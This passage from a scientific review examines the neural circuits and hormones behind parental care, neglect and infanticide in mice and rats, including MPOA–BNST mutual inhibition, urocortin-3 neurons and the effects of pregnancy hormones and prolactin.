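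A lasting inclination to care should persist while a mother builds a nest or crouches over her litter. The signal did not rise during either, which looks like a serious problem for the state view, but the method may have hidden a steady signal. Kohl and colleagues measured each response against the activity two to five seconds before the event. If the neurons had been somewhat more active throughout a long bout of care, this comparison would have canceled out the increase.

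The output to the periaqueductal gray looks more like a command, since its activity rose specifically during grooming and stimulating it produced grooming. Recordings from individual neurons also show more detail than a general inclination would require. Miyamichi reports that after the hormones of pregnancy remodel the galanin neurons, fewer of them respond during retrieval, and their pattern of activity is easier to distinguish from responses unrelated to pups.

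The stimulation experiments by Wei and colleagues don't settle whether these neurons command retrieval or create a parental state. The same light made mice retrieve or mount depending on which animal was with them, and a simple command to retrieve wouldn't cause mounting. But the mice also picked up rubber blocks, which a specifically parental state shouldn't make them do. The light wasn't targeted to one kind of neuron, so it may have produced a mixture of drives.

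The two views are compatible if the galanin population as a whole sustains an inclination to care while some of its outputs help carry out particular acts. This combined account fits the evidence better than either view alone. A stronger test would follow many individual neurons through a full bout of care, including long periods of nursing, and check whether any stay active when the mother changes what she is doing.

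### The same neurons in mating, sleep and social contact

No known brain region, including the MPOA, is dedicated solely to parenting. *Parenting* points out that every area that lesion and drug studies have implicated in care is also critical for other behaviors.

Wu and colleagues tested whether parenting and mating use the same MPOA cells. The product of the *c-Fos* gene appears first in a cell's nucleus and later in its cytoplasm, so its position shows which of two recent events activated the cell. When males repeated the same behavior, about 70% of the signals overlapped. When they mated and cared for pups in turn, only 20–30% did. The two behaviors therefore activate mostly different cells, though the comparison used just two animals in each group.

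The separation is incomplete in other experiments too. Males that had lost galanin neurons took longer to mount a female and spent less time mounting. Activating these neurons didn't increase mating, but it did make males move around more and fight each other less. Other galanin neurons in the preoptic area contribute to sleep.

*Esr1* neurons have an even wider range of functions. Jamieson and Kohl list parenting, mating and torpor among them. The role in torpor fits the steady fall in body temperature that Li and colleagues saw when they activated such neurons in virgin males. This range also makes the effects of stimulation harder to interpret, because activating the whole group may trigger several functions at once.

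Calcitonin-receptor neurons respond to adult company as well as to pups, which makes them a weaker candidate for a parenting population than they might seem. Fukumitsu, Yoshihara and colleagues note in *In vivo recording from calcitonin receptor-expressing neurons in the medial preoptic area* that both exposure to pups and living with other adult females activate these neurons, and that the neurons support social contact between virgin females. *Amylin-Calcitonin receptor signaling in the medial preoptic area mediates affiliative social behaviors* also describes activity in these neurons when females reunite after isolation.

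Some of this overlap may be an artifact of the labels. A labeled group with a dozen cell types could contain one type for parenting and another for mating, and manipulating the whole group would affect both. But some individual neurons may serve several behaviors, especially related ones such as staying close to a pup or a companion. The experiments so far can't show how much of the overlap comes from each source.

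### From state to movement

The pathway from the MPOA is less well understood closer to the muscles. Jamieson and Kohl mention a possible route through the retrorubral field, a small midbrain region, to motor centers in the brainstem. Researchers know little about this route and don't know how the motor centers coordinate the jaw, neck and legs to carry a pup without injuring it.

Researchers also don't know how sorting neurons by the regions they project to relates to sorting them by gene expression, which Miyamichi lists as an open question. Until they do, they can't say whether the galanin neurons that drive grooming are a distinct cell type or the same type as other galanin neurons but with a different connection.

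It is also unclear how a mouse sniffs a pup, picks it up, carries it and lets go in the right order when the pools of galanin neurons receive similar inputs. Small differences in input might activate the pools at different moments, or the sensation of completing one act might trigger the next. Mutual inhibition between the MPOA and the BNST helps determine whether the animal cares for the pup or attacks it, but doesn't explain the order of the steps once care has begun.

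## The neurons that drive neglect and infanticide, and what tips the balance

An adult that ignores or kills a pup may have a weak drive to care, a separate drive to attack or avoid infants that overrides care, or both. The evidence reviewed in *Parenting* suggests that in infanticide, the care circuits become less active while dedicated circuits promote the attack.

Disabling part of the attack system can therefore allow parental care to emerge. Jamieson and Kohl report that damage to the medial amygdala makes infanticidal male rats parental, much as removing the vomeronasal organ does in male mice. The best-studied neurons that oppose care are further along the pathway, in the BNST and the perifornical area.

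### Neurons in the BNST and MPOA that inhibit each other

Virgin female laboratory mice seldom attack pups, so infanticide is hard to study in them. In *Antagonistic circuits mediating infanticide and maternal care in female mice*, Mei, Yan and colleagues (2023) therefore used Rockland-Swiss mice, a strain whose virgin females are unusually prone to kill pups. They studied neurons with estrogen receptor alpha in the principal nucleus, a subdivision of the BNST.

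According to Miyamichi, the BNST neurons were active when a female investigated a pup in a hostile way and when she attacked it. Females needed these neurons to commit infanticide, and activating them was enough to cause it. The *Esr1* neurons of the MPOA, which have the same receptor, were active during pup retrieval instead.

The team then made the nerve fibers of one group sensitive to light and recorded electrical currents in the other. Activating the fibers from the BNST inhibited most of the *Esr1* neurons in the MPOA, and activating the fibers from the MPOA inhibited the BNST neurons. The fibers connected directly to the neurons they inhibited.

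In living mice, silencing the connection from the MPOA to the BNST made females kill pups, and activating it stopped infanticide. Silencing and activating the connection from the BNST to the MPOA had the opposite effects. This is stronger evidence for a two-way switch than showing that one group of neurons promotes care and the other promotes attack, because two independent groups could do that too.

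Motherhood shifts the balance between the two groups. The MPOA neurons were easier to excite in mothers than in virgins, and the BNST neurons were much harder to excite. Serotonin may contribute to the change. Xiao, Chen and colleagues found in *Concerted actions of distinct serotonin neurons orchestrate female pup care behavior* that serotonin neurons projecting to the MPOA promote care in mothers, while a different set projecting to the BNST suppresses interaction with pups in virgin females.

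Mei and colleagues followed this up in males in 2026. Jamieson and Kohl cite that work as showing that BNST and MPOA neurons with the estrogen receptor oppose each other in both sexes. Virgin males may therefore attack more often than virgin females because the balance between these neurons differs, even though the circuit is the same. *Paternal behavior is controlled by preoptic Trpc5 neurons* had earlier reported that activating the MPOA neurons makes virgin males less likely to attack, which fits this explanation.

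But the BNST also contributes to maternal care, so it would be a mistake to call it an infanticide center. Jamieson and Kohl report that damaging or inhibiting it disrupts pup retrieval in rat mothers, and that temporarily inactivating it impairs the onset and maintenance of maternal behavior in sheep. Even the neurons with the estrogen receptor have other roles. According to *Estrogen Receptor Alpha–Expressing Neurons in Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis*, silencing them in the principal nucleus of male mice suppresses mating and aggression.

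The rhomboid nucleus, another part of the BNST, contributes to attacks by males. Tsuneoka, Tokita and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct preoptic-BST nuclei dissociate paternal and infanticidal behavior in mice*, looked for the brain areas behind males' change from infanticide to care. Miyamichi reports that Fos staining in the rhomboid nucleus closely tracked a male's motivation to attack pups, and that damage to the nucleus inhibited infanticide in virgin males.

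### Urocortin-3 neurons in the perifornical area

Autry, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Urocortin-3 neurons in the mouse perifornical area promote infant-directed neglect and aggression*, found a group of neurons that seems more specific to infants. They compared Fos staining in three mothers, three fathers and five virgin males that had attacked pups. The perifornical area differed most clearly and was much more active in the attackers. About 55% of its active cells made urocortin-3, a short signaling peptide.

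Attacks on pups by virgin males activated these urocortin-3 neurons, but fights between males, maternal defense, hunting, feeding and acute stress did not. Three virgin females that attacked pups showed a similar trend, but it was not statistically significant. The number of these neurons did not differ by sex or mating history, so the difference in behavior probably comes from how active the neurons are.

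To test whether males need these neurons to attack pups, the team used light to silence the neurons in eight infanticidal virgin males and compared them with six controls. Fewer of the silenced males attacked, and those that did took longer to start. They still fought adult intruders and investigated pups for as long as before. The reduction in attacks was even larger in a later session, held within about a day and without the light.

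Silencing these neurons stopped the males from attacking pups, but it did not make them care for the pups during the five-minute test. They might have become parental with more time.

The team also activated the neurons in 16 virgin females, with the light on in the first and third sessions and off in the second. Fifteen control females got better at retrieving pups from one session to the next. The stimulated females retrieved fewer pups in the third session than in either of the first two, even though the light was also on in the first. Three of them rattled their tails, a sign of aggression, but attacks did not become significantly more common.

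A drug that activated the neurons for longer had a larger effect. Eleven females given it retrieved 18% of the pups, while ten controls retrieved 70%. The treated females investigated pups as much as the controls did and only a few became aggressive, so their behavior looks more like neglect than fear or hostility.

The urocortin-3 neurons project to several regions, and Autry and colleagues activated three of these projections separately in groups of about ten virgin females.

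| Target | Average current in responding cells | Effect of activating the projection |
|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial hypothalamus | 10 picoamperes | Shorter investigation of pups and less retrieval, no aggression |
| Lateral septum | 21 picoamperes | Less retrieval and grooming; brief aggression in 30% of females and escape behavior in 2 of 10 |
| Amygdalohippocampal area | 47 picoamperes | Biting or rough carrying in 55% of females, with less retrieval, grooming and time in the nest |

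The largest currents were in the amygdalohippocampal area, at the rear of the amygdala, and activating that projection also caused the most aggression. However, when the team injected tracers into two of the targets, 50–60% of the urocortin-3 neurons contained both tracers, so many of these neurons branch to more than one target. Light on one branch can send impulses back along the nerve fiber and into the others, so the three effects may be less separate than they appear in the table.

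The amygdalohippocampal area sends excitatory fibers to the MPOA. *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals* reports that activating the neurons that send these fibers increased infanticide in fathers and in males living with a pregnant mate. This seems odd because the MPOA is at the center of the care circuit, but the fibers may excite MPOA cells that inhibit the caregiving neurons.

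Autry and colleagues also traced which cells send signals to the urocortin-3 neurons. The two main sources were the MPOA and the paraventricular nucleus. About half of the MPOA input came from galanin neurons, which are mostly inhibitory. Some cells in the paraventricular nucleus make corticotropin-releasing hormone (CRH), which starts the body's hormonal response to stress. The urocortin-3 neurons can therefore receive signals about both care and stress.

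### A toy model of the switch

A small mathematical model helps to show why two groups of neurons that inhibit each other can act as a switch. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are arbitrary:

care activity = max(0, C − w × attack activity)

attack activity = max(0, A − w × care activity)

C is the total drive to care, including the effects of pup odors and hormones. A is the drive to attack, and w is how strongly each group inhibits the other. The "max" keeps activity from falling below zero.

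Suppose C is 1.0, A is 0.8 and w is 1.5. If care activity starts at 1.0, the attack neurons receive 0.8 − 1.5 × 1.0 = −0.7 and are silent. Nothing then inhibits the care neurons, so they stay at 1.0. But if attack activity starts at 0.8, the care neurons receive 1.0 − 1.5 × 0.8 = −0.2 and are silent, so the attack neurons stay at 0.8. Two animals with identical drives can therefore treat a pup in opposite ways, depending on which group of neurons was active first.

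Now suppose C rises to 1.3 in the attacking animal. The care neurons receive 1.3 − 1.2 = 0.1 and start to fire. This reduces attack activity to 0.65, which lets care activity rise to about 0.33, and so on until the attack neurons are silent. When C returns to 1.0, the animal keeps caring, because 1.0 is still enough to silence the attack neurons. They could fire again only if C fell below 0.53 (0.8 divided by 1.5).

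So a temporary push can have a lasting effect, and some of the mouse results seem to fit this pattern. Autry and colleagues found that if virgin females first met pups without stimulation and cared for them, activating the females' urocortin-3 neurons in later sessions no longer stopped that care. The males that continued to spare pups after the silencing ended also fit the pattern.

But persistence in the model depends on continuous activity, and the mice went hours without pups between sessions. The first encounter more likely changed the strength of connections in the brain. In the model, this would be a lasting change in C, A or w.

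Another result fits only if mothers have different drives from virgins. *Estrogen Receptor Alpha–Expressing Neurons in Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis* reports that activating the BNST neurons with light suppressed maternal behavior during lactation, and that the behavior returned to normal once the light went off. With C at 1.0 and A at 0.8, a mother that the light had pushed into attacking would have kept attacking after it went off. If C is 1.3 instead, care is the only stable state and she recovers. Lowering A below 0.67 would also be enough. Mei and colleagues found changes in mothers in both directions, toward a higher C and a lower A.

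The model handles neglect badly. With C at 1.0, silencing the attack neurons always produces care, whereas the males in Autry and colleagues' study neither attacked pups nor cared for them. The model also reduces many brain areas to two numbers and cannot represent a delay of weeks. It is mainly useful for separating two questions that are easy to confuse: how strong each drive is, and whether a change in behavior will last once its cause has gone.

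### Hunger and the estrous cycle

Food deprivation can make virgin female mice neglect or attack pups they would otherwise tolerate. Cao, Ammari and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression*, traced this to the MPOA, where signals about hunger and the estrous cycle converge. In the same year, Alcantara and colleagues described a circuit linking feeding and parenting.

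Jamieson and Kohl combine the two studies into one mechanism. Hunger activates neurons in the arcuate nucleus of the mouse hypothalamus that make agouti-related peptide (AGRP). These neurons release neuropeptide Y and the inhibitory transmitter GABA onto MPOA neurons. Activating the AGRP neurons can itself cause neglect or attacks, so food deprivation doesn't act just by making the mouse physically weak.

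Not every hungry female attacks pups. The ratio of progesterone to estradiol changes over the estrous cycle and alters how excitable the MPOA neurons are, which affects how likely neuropeptide Y is to suppress them enough to cause an attack.

The toy model shows why the same hunger could have different results. If hunger lowers C by 0.4, a female that starts at 1.0 drops to 0.6 and keeps caring, while one that starts at 0.8 drops to 0.4, below the threshold of 0.53, and attacks. A small hormonal difference that has no visible effect in a well-fed mouse can therefore determine whether a hungry one attacks.

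Hungry virgin mice of both sexes also eat less when pups are present, so parenting and feeding compete in both directions. Activating excitatory neurons in the MPOA is enough to inhibit feeding.

Repeated exposure to pups (sensitization) prevents food deprivation from making virgin females attack them. These females have never been pregnant, so the protection doesn't require the hormones of pregnancy. But experience may not protect every part of care. Jamieson and Kohl report that fasting also increases neuropeptide Y signaling in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a source of serotonin in the brainstem, and that this helps suppress maternal care.

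### Stress

The strongest evidence that stress signals can make an adult neglect or kill pups comes from injecting CRH into the brain. Pedersen and colleagues did this in 1991 in virgin female rats that had no ovaries and had been given steroid hormones. Jamieson and Kohl report that CRH suppressed retrieval and grooming, and that higher doses led the rats to kill pups. Prior experience made the suppression weaker and shorter, and prevented the killing.

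The effect of CRH depends on where it acts. In the MPOA it impairs retrieval and especially nursing, while in the upper front part of the BNST it causes maternal neglect. The CRH neurons that connect to the urocortin-3 neurons may be another route. But acute stress alone did not produce significant Fos staining in the urocortin-3 neurons, so that route may matter only when a pup is present, or only under more severe stress.

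Parental behavior is harder to disrupt in mouse mothers. Jamieson and Kohl describe it as remarkably resistant to stress around the time of birth and to corticosterone, the main stress hormone in rodents. When a threat appears, a mother tends to run to an exposed pup and carry it to safety instead of fleeing. A pathway from the medial prefrontal cortex to *Esr1* neurons in the MPOA seems to drive this response.

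Preliminary tests by Autry and colleagues also suggest that parents are resistant to manipulation of the urocortin-3 neurons. Activating these neurons had no effect on mothers' behavior, and silencing them had no effect on fathers' behavior. The team did not pursue these tests, so they are weak evidence.

Stress can still affect mothers, however. Jamieson and Kohl also cite studies in which stress or corticosterone during pregnancy changed how rats and mice later cared for their young. The claim that mothers resist stress is based on 2026 work on appetitive maternal behavior, the effort a mother makes to reach and collect her pups. Nursing and other quieter parts of care could be more vulnerable. The type and timing of the stress probably matter too.

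### Mating, elapsed time and surroundings

Young mice of both sexes help care for infants, but after puberty males typically become aggressive toward pups. Sex hormones contribute to this change. Jamieson and Kohl report that giving males estradiol or dihydrotestosterone, a potent form of testosterone, made them more aggressive toward pups later. The treatment also changed how neurons communicate in the rhomboid nucleus of the BNST.

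Akst writes in *The Infanticidal-to-Paternal Switch* that adult male mice often kill pups they encounter unless they mated about three weeks earlier. Frederick vom Saal's experiments in the 1980s linked the decline in infanticide after mating to ejaculation and the time since ejaculation.

A mouse pregnancy also lasts about three weeks, so a male that mated that long ago is likely to meet pups around the time his own litter is born. This timing protects his offspring without his having to recognize them individually, but he may also spare, and even care for, pups that another male fathered. McCarthy and vom Saal found that mating also inhibits infanticide in wild male house mice, so laboratory breeding didn't create the effect.

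Factors other than mating also affect whether males attack pups. Expectant fathers that live with their mate may still attack pups early in the pregnancy, but *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals* reports that these attacks tend to decrease as birth approaches. Activating the neurons that connect the amygdalohippocampal area to the MPOA disrupts this decline. Living with a female and the passage of time could both contribute to the decline, but Miyamichi says that what triggers the underlying changes in the brain remains an open question.

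Inhibition between the BNST and the MPOA works within fractions of a second, so it can't by itself time a three-week interval. Something slower, such as gradual changes in connections or gene activity, must shift the balance between them.

In some species, males can care for pups before becoming fathers. Male African striped mice, for example, range from caring to hostile toward pups. Rogers and colleagues reported in 2026 that agouti, a gene better known for its effect on coat color, integrates cues from a male's environment and regulates his behavior toward pups. According to Popular Science's *Biologists discover gene that may determine ‘good’ and ‘bad’ dads*, social circumstances and genetics together drive males to care for pups or attack them.

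According to Neuroscience News, MPOA neurons became more active when males encountered a pup, and more so in caring males than in neglectful ones. Rogers said that neither pregnancy nor parenthood caused the change in these males' brains. The higher activity is only correlated with caring, and could partly result from it.

### Why infanticide evolved, and what it can say about humans

Infanticide can benefit the killer, though biologists once regarded it as abnormal behavior. Autry and colleagues credit Sarah Hrdy's work on langur monkeys and research on other mammals with revealing the benefits. A male that kills another male's infants may be able to mate with their mother sooner, because nursing usually suppresses her reproductive cycle. Either sex may also reduce competition for food or other resources by killing unrelated young.

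Females sometimes neglect or kill their own young when food is scarce or predators are common. This can increase the number of offspring a mother raises over her lifetime if the litter would probably have died anyway and she survives to breed again. Competition for resources more plausibly explains the attacks by hungry virgin females, since the pups aren't theirs.

These explanations concern how infanticide affects reproduction over many generations. They don't imply that a mouse is trying to achieve those effects. They also don't show that every attack is adaptive, because a drive that evolved in the wild can lead a caged mouse to attack pups without any reproductive benefit.

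Infanticide is not limited to mice, and Li (2024) describes it as widespread among sexually inexperienced mammals. In mandarin voles, virgins of both sexes may either care for pups or kill them, so a tendency to infanticide can exist in a species where both parents care for their young.

There is much less to say about humans. Autry and colleagues note that stress is a major risk factor in both sexes for mental disorders around the time of birth, and for the problems these disorders cause between parents and infants, which makes the links between stress and parenting in mice worth studying. But a parent with depression who struggles to respond to their own baby has little in common with a virgin male mouse attacking an unfamiliar pup, and most of the mouse experiments tested animals that had never had young.

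Dayu Lin, who with Mei led the study of female mice, cautions in an NYU Langone announcement that it is unclear whether the BNST and MPOA have the same roles in humans. Human infanticide also involves mental illness, intentions and social circumstances that these experiments don't reproduce, so the mouse findings can't explain why a particular person harmed a child.

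## How pregnancy hormones and prolactin prepare the brain for care

Most wild female house mice attack pups until they have their own litter, and virgin female rats usually ignore them. After a pregnancy of about three weeks, females of both species care for newborns straight away. A first-time mother may never have met a pup before, so biologists have long looked for a cause in her blood. *A Neuro-hormonal Circuit for Paternal Behavior Controlled by a Hypothalamic Network Oscillation* describes a classic experiment that supported this idea, in which virgin female rats began to behave maternally after a transfusion of blood plasma from a lactating mother.

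Plasma carries many hormones. The main candidates for preparing the brain for care are two steroids, progesterone and estradiol (a form of estrogen), and the lactogenic hormones, which stimulate milk production. The lactogenic hormones all act on the same receptor, and they include prolactin and the placental lactogens, which come from the placenta.

A hormone can change a neuron's electrical activity within seconds or minutes, and this effect fades when the hormone does. It can also change which genes the neuron uses, which takes hours or days but can leave the neuron with new receptors or connections. A mother might therefore care for her pups because hormones are acting on her brain at that moment, or because they have already changed the structure of its neurons.

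### Hormone levels from mating to weaning

In mice and rats, prolactin is one of the first hormones to change. Mating sets off two surges of prolactin a day, which continue for the first nine days of pregnancy (Georgescu, Swart and colleagues, 2021, *The Prolactin Family of Hormones as Regulators of Maternal Mood and Behavior*). These surges keep the ovary able to sustain the pregnancy.

In the second half of pregnancy, the placenta becomes the main source of lactogenic hormones. It releases placental lactogen I and then placental lactogen II, which also act on the mother's hypothalamus to suppress her own prolactin until late in pregnancy. Progesterone and estradiol rise steeply as pregnancy advances, then drop sharply once the mother has expelled the placentas. Suckling keeps her prolactin high for as long as she nurses. By a month after birth, the hormones have returned to their pre-pregnancy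 levels.

In women, placental lactogen rises from early pregnancy until birth. Both placental lactogen and human growth hormone act on the prolactin receptor, so prolactin levels alone are a poor measure of how strongly a pregnant woman's prolactin receptors are being stimulated.

The order of these changes matters as well as their size. Jamieson and Kohl describe experiments in which estradiol made female rats without ovaries retrieve and care for pups sooner, while progesterone alone did not. But giving the rats progesterone for 4 to 10 days beforehand made them respond more strongly to estradiol, and at lower doses. In mice, estradiol brought on maternal behavior within hours after progesterone treatment ended, but continuing the estradiol for a long time made the mice worse at retrieving pups and building nests.

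So the same dose of estradiol can help or hinder care, depending on what came before it and how long it lasts. One proposed explanation is that progesterone changes how MPOA neurons package their DNA, making it easier for estradiol to switch on certain genes. In the other direction, *Reproductive function and behaviors* lists the progesterone receptor gene among those that estrogen receptors control directly. Jamieson and Kohl caution that the molecular details are still incomplete.

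### What estradiol and progesterone do to galanin neurons

Ammari, Monaca and colleagues (2023), in *Hormone-mediated neural remodeling orchestrates parenting onset during pregnancy*, traced the effects of both steroids to the galanin neurons of the MPOA. They first gave pups to ten female mice at regular intervals before, during and after pregnancy. Virgins took about 478 seconds on average to retrieve a pup, while females on day 18 of pregnancy, shortly before birth, took about 40. The late-pregnant females also retrieved, crouched, built nests and groomed in sequence, whereas virgins mostly repeated a cycle of sniffing, grooming and entering the nest.

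The improvement in these mice depended on the hormones of pregnancy, not on their repeated exposure to pups. It also appeared in nine other females that met pups only twice, once as virgins and once on day 18, and in females that met pups for the first time on day 18. Ten females without ovaries met pups repeatedly over a similar period and showed no such change.

The team then used a virus to delete either estrogen receptor alpha or the progesterone receptor from the MPOA of adult females. Neither deletion changed how virgins treated pups, but each completely blocked the increases in retrieval, crouching and time in the nest that normally occur during pregnancy. Deleting either receptor from the galanin neurons alone had the same result. Each group had only 5 to 13 mice, but the effect was consistent across both sets of experiments.

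These females could still care for pups. They approached pups as quickly as normal females did and behaved toward them much as virgins do. But they were worse mothers after giving birth, so neither the hormones of birth nor the presence of their own litter made up for the missing preparation.

The team recorded from single galanin neurons in brain slices from pregnant mice to find out what the hormones had changed. By day 18, these neurons fired less without stimulation, and more of them were silent. They were also easier to excite and less prone to depolarization block, in which a neuron stops firing because its input is too strong. They had grown more dendritic spines, the small protrusions where a neuron receives most of its excitatory signals, and received more of those signals. Most of these changes had begun by day 10. Neighboring MPOA neurons that don't make galanin did not change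 in the same way.

Deleting one receptor at a time separated the effects of the two hormones.

| Change in galanin neurons during pregnancy | Receptor it depends on | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Less firing at rest | Estrogen receptor alpha | Still present just after birth, gone a month later |
| Easier to excite | Estrogen receptor alpha | Gone just after birth |
| More spines and excitatory inputs | Progesterone receptor | Still present a month after birth |

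A neuron's response to a pup can be easier to detect if the neuron is quieter at rest. For example, if a neuron fires 10 times a second when a pup appears, the cells it connects to can detect the pup much more easily when its resting rate is once a second rather than 5 times (these numbers are only an illustration). Recordings from living mice fit this explanation. Using a miniature microscope, researchers detected 162 active galanin neurons in five virgin mice but only 77 in the same mice on day 18 of pregnancy. The neurons that were quietest at rest tended to respond most selectively to pups, although resting activity accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in selectivity.

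A month after birth, the number of active neurons had largely returned to its earlier level. But the neurons still distinguished pups from other animals and objects better than they had before pregnancy, and most of the improvements in care remained. The new inputs seem the most likely reason these changes last. Ammari and colleagues call this rewiring permanent, which goes beyond their evidence, because a month is a small part of a mouse's life.

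The new inputs can't fully explain the improvement either, because females without the estrogen receptor grew them as usual and still failed to improve. Ammari and colleagues suggest that estradiol helps during pregnancy by silencing some galanin neurons, so that the new inputs form mainly on those that remain active. Estradiol would then be necessary while the circuit is being rebuilt but not afterward. Deleting the receptor after birth, once the inputs are in place, would test this. Ammari and colleagues also think the new excitatory signals may come from regions that carry information about pups, since most local MPOA neurons are inhibitory.

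### Prolactin and the abandoned litters

As early as 1935, experimenters made virgin female rats behave maternally by repeatedly injecting them with prolactin. Later experimenters removed the ovaries and pituitary from virgin rats. Georgescu and colleagues report that replacing estradiol and progesterone did not make these females maternal, but adding prolactin did. The rats in the experiments on hormone order had lost only their ovaries, so their own prolactin may have contributed to those results. Prolactin isn't essential, though, because even rats without a pituitary can start caring for pups after long exposure to them.

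Prolactin is too large to pass from the blood into the brain by itself. A transport system carries it across, although nobody has identified the molecule responsible. In the brain, prolactin acts strongly on the MPOA. Infusing it into this region made virgin rats maternal at lower doses than infusing it into the brain's fluid-filled spaces. Placental lactogen had the same effect, and a drug that blocks the prolactin receptor delayed the start of care.

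Lucas and colleagues tested mice with a faulty gene for the prolactin receptor in 1998. Virgin females with no working copy were much worse at retrieving pups and crouching over them, and so were mothers with only one working copy. The team could not test mothers with no working copy, because the ovary needs prolactin to maintain a pregnancy. The mutation was present throughout the body from conception, so the experiment could not show where or when prolactin acts.

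In 2017, Brown and colleagues addressed the first problem by deleting the receptor from the MPOA of adult females. The mice became pregnant, gave birth and could still produce milk, but abandoned their pups shortly afterward. *A reduction in voluntary physical activity in early pregnancy in mice* (Ladyman, Carter and colleagues, 2021) repeated the deletion in nine females. None of their pups was alive on the third day, while the litters of eight control mothers survived. This is one of the largest effects on parental care in any hormone experiment. The same University of Otago group ran both studies, so a replication elsewhere would still be useful.

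Ladyman and colleagues were mainly interested in exercise. Female mice normally halve their wheel running, roughly, within days of mating, long before the pregnancy makes them heavy. Females without the prolactin receptor in the MPOA did not reduce their running at all during the first three days, and they ran more than controls until late pregnancy.

The mothers probably didn't lose their litters just because they were too restless to stay in the nest. Mothers in another group in the same study also ran more than normal in the first days after birth, but their pups survived. These mothers lacked the prolactin receptor in many forebrain neurons but kept about half of the prolactin response in the MPOA.

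It is less clear which MPOA neurons need prolactin. Georgescu and colleagues found that litters survived even when their mothers lacked the receptor in inhibitory neurons, excitatory neurons or both. They suggest that the few cells that kept the receptor were enough because MPOA neurons are so densely connected to each other. These mice also lost the receptor through breeding, which may have given other cells more time to compensate than the virus did. Mothers without the receptor in their inhibitory neurons retrieved pups normally in the home cage but showed less motivation to reach them in a T-shaped maze, so an easy test can miss a weaker drive.

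The MPOA deletions also can't show when prolactin matters, because the receptor was missing both before and after birth. Drug studies suggest that prolactin matters in both periods. Bromocriptine, which suppresses prolactin, made mice worse at retrieving pups when given only during the first three days of pregnancy. It had a similar effect in rats when given during lactation. However, bromocriptine works by activating dopamine receptors, so it may also affect a mother's behavior in ways that don't involve prolactin.

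Prolactin probably acts on the MPOA mostly by changing gene activity. Georgescu and colleagues point out that it changes the electrical activity of only about a quarter of the cells there within minutes, compared with about 70% of cells that have the receptor in the arcuate nucleus. But galanin neurons may be an exception. In brain slices from virgin male mice, prolactin quickly excited 11 of 13 galanin neurons, and the effect wore off after washout. It also increased the excitatory signals they received. Prolactin can therefore make the care circuit briefly more responsive as well as change it over days.

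### How prolactin makes some neurons sensitive to oxytocin

*Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting* (December 2025) traced one of these slower changes in detail, in excitatory neurons of the anteroventral periventricular nucleus (AvPe), a thin strip of the preoptic area beside one of the brain's fluid-filled spaces. The researchers identified these neurons partly by a receptor called Brs3.

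When pups entered the cage, these neurons became active in seven mothers but not in seven fathers, six virgin females or five virgin males. The activity peaked in the first minute and then declined, so the neurons seem to signal the mother's first contact with pups more than the care that follows.

The researchers compared gene activity in these neurons across the four groups and found 81 genes whose activity differed, 75 of them specifically in mothers. One of the 75 was the oxytocin receptor gene, whose activity was almost undetectable in the other groups. The protein STAT5b carries prolactin's signal from the prolactin receptor to the DNA. In mothers, the stretches of DNA that STAT5b can bind near the oxytocin receptor gene were more accessible than in the other groups.

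This suggests that high prolactin during lactation switches on the oxytocin receptor gene and makes the neurons sensitive to oxytocin, so they fire when the mother meets a pup and her brain releases oxytocin. A drug that imitates oxytocin strongly activated these neurons in brain slices from mothers but had no effect in slices from virgins, which supports the last step. The gene's activity changes slowly, but the change lets the neurons respond quickly to a pup. Unlike the new spines on galanin neurons, this sensitivity may disappear when prolactin falls after weaning.

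In separate experiments, the team deleted the prolactin receptor and the oxytocin receptor from excitatory AvPe neurons in mice, comparing eight treated mothers with eight controls each time. Mothers lacking either receptor in these neurons took longer to retrieve pups, but their grooming, crouching and nest building were normal. The deletions also affected three other kinds of excitatory neuron in the AvPe, although none of these makes the oxytocin receptor or has a known role in parenting.

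In virgin females, the team did the opposite and gave the Brs3 neurons a prolactin receptor that is always active. Ten of these females retrieved pups and started nests sooner than ten controls, and spent longer crouching over them. Prolactin signaling in this one small group of cells can therefore improve care without a pregnancy.

But silencing these neurons with a drug in seven mothers made no notable difference to care. This is strange, because removing a receptor from the same neurons slows retrieval. The researchers suggest that the long-term loss of the receptor may change the surrounding circuit, and the drug may also have only partly silenced the neurons. In any case, the effects are far smaller than those of removing the prolactin receptor from the MPOA, so most of prolactin's influence on mothers must come through other cells.

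The Brs3 neurons probably work by activating the MPOA neurons that make both galanin and the calcitonin receptor. Artificially activating the Brs3 neurons with no pups present raised the share of these MPOA neurons showing Fos from 12.8% to 45.6% in virgin females, almost as much as in the mothers described earlier (from 7.7% to 48.1%). The pathway already works in virgins, but pups don't normally activate it until prolactin has changed the Brs3 neurons.

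Motherhood also changed the MPOA neurons at the other end of the pathway. In mothers, these neurons could take nearly twice as much electrical current as in other animals before entering depolarization block, and they reached a higher maximum firing rate. Ammari and colleagues had found a similar resistance to depolarization block in late pregnancy, but soon after birth the galanin neurons in their mice were no longer easier to excite. The results may differ because the two studies recorded from different sets of cells.

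### Prolactin and testosterone in fathers

Male mice never go through pregnancy, yet fathers care for pups. *A Neuro-hormonal Circuit for Paternal Behavior Controlled by a Hypothalamic Network Oscillation* compared male mice with male rats of a common laboratory strain, which avoid pups even after becoming fathers. The mice had more than four times as much prolactin in their blood as the rats.

The difference seems to start with dopamine neurons in the arcuate nucleus, which keep prolactin low. These neurons are active in waves that come about every six seconds in male rats and about every two seconds in male mice. When experimenters used light to impose similar rhythms on slices of mouse brain, the slow rhythm released dopamine steadily, while the fast one released a burst that soon faded. Male mice should therefore have less dopamine holding back their prolactin. Imposing different rhythms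 on these neurons in living mouse fathers changed their prolactin levels and how they cared for pups.

The team also deleted the prolactin receptor from the MPOA of six male mice before they mated. As fathers, these mice retrieved, groomed and crouched over pups less than the six control males did. Rat fathers given prolactin spent more time near pups, grooming them and crouching over them, but their increase in retrieval was not statistically significant.

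The rat experiment shows that male rats have a care circuit that prolactin can activate. But the injection raised prolactin to about the level of a lactating mother, which is more than 50 times the level in a mouse father, so the experiment doesn't show that a modest natural difference in prolactin is why mouse fathers are more caring than rat fathers.

Prolactin also doesn't explain why male mice stop killing pups after mating. Virgin male mice had as much prolactin as fathers. The same injection had no effect on how virgin male rats behaved toward pups. Prolactin therefore seems to support care only in males already changed by mating or by something that follows it.

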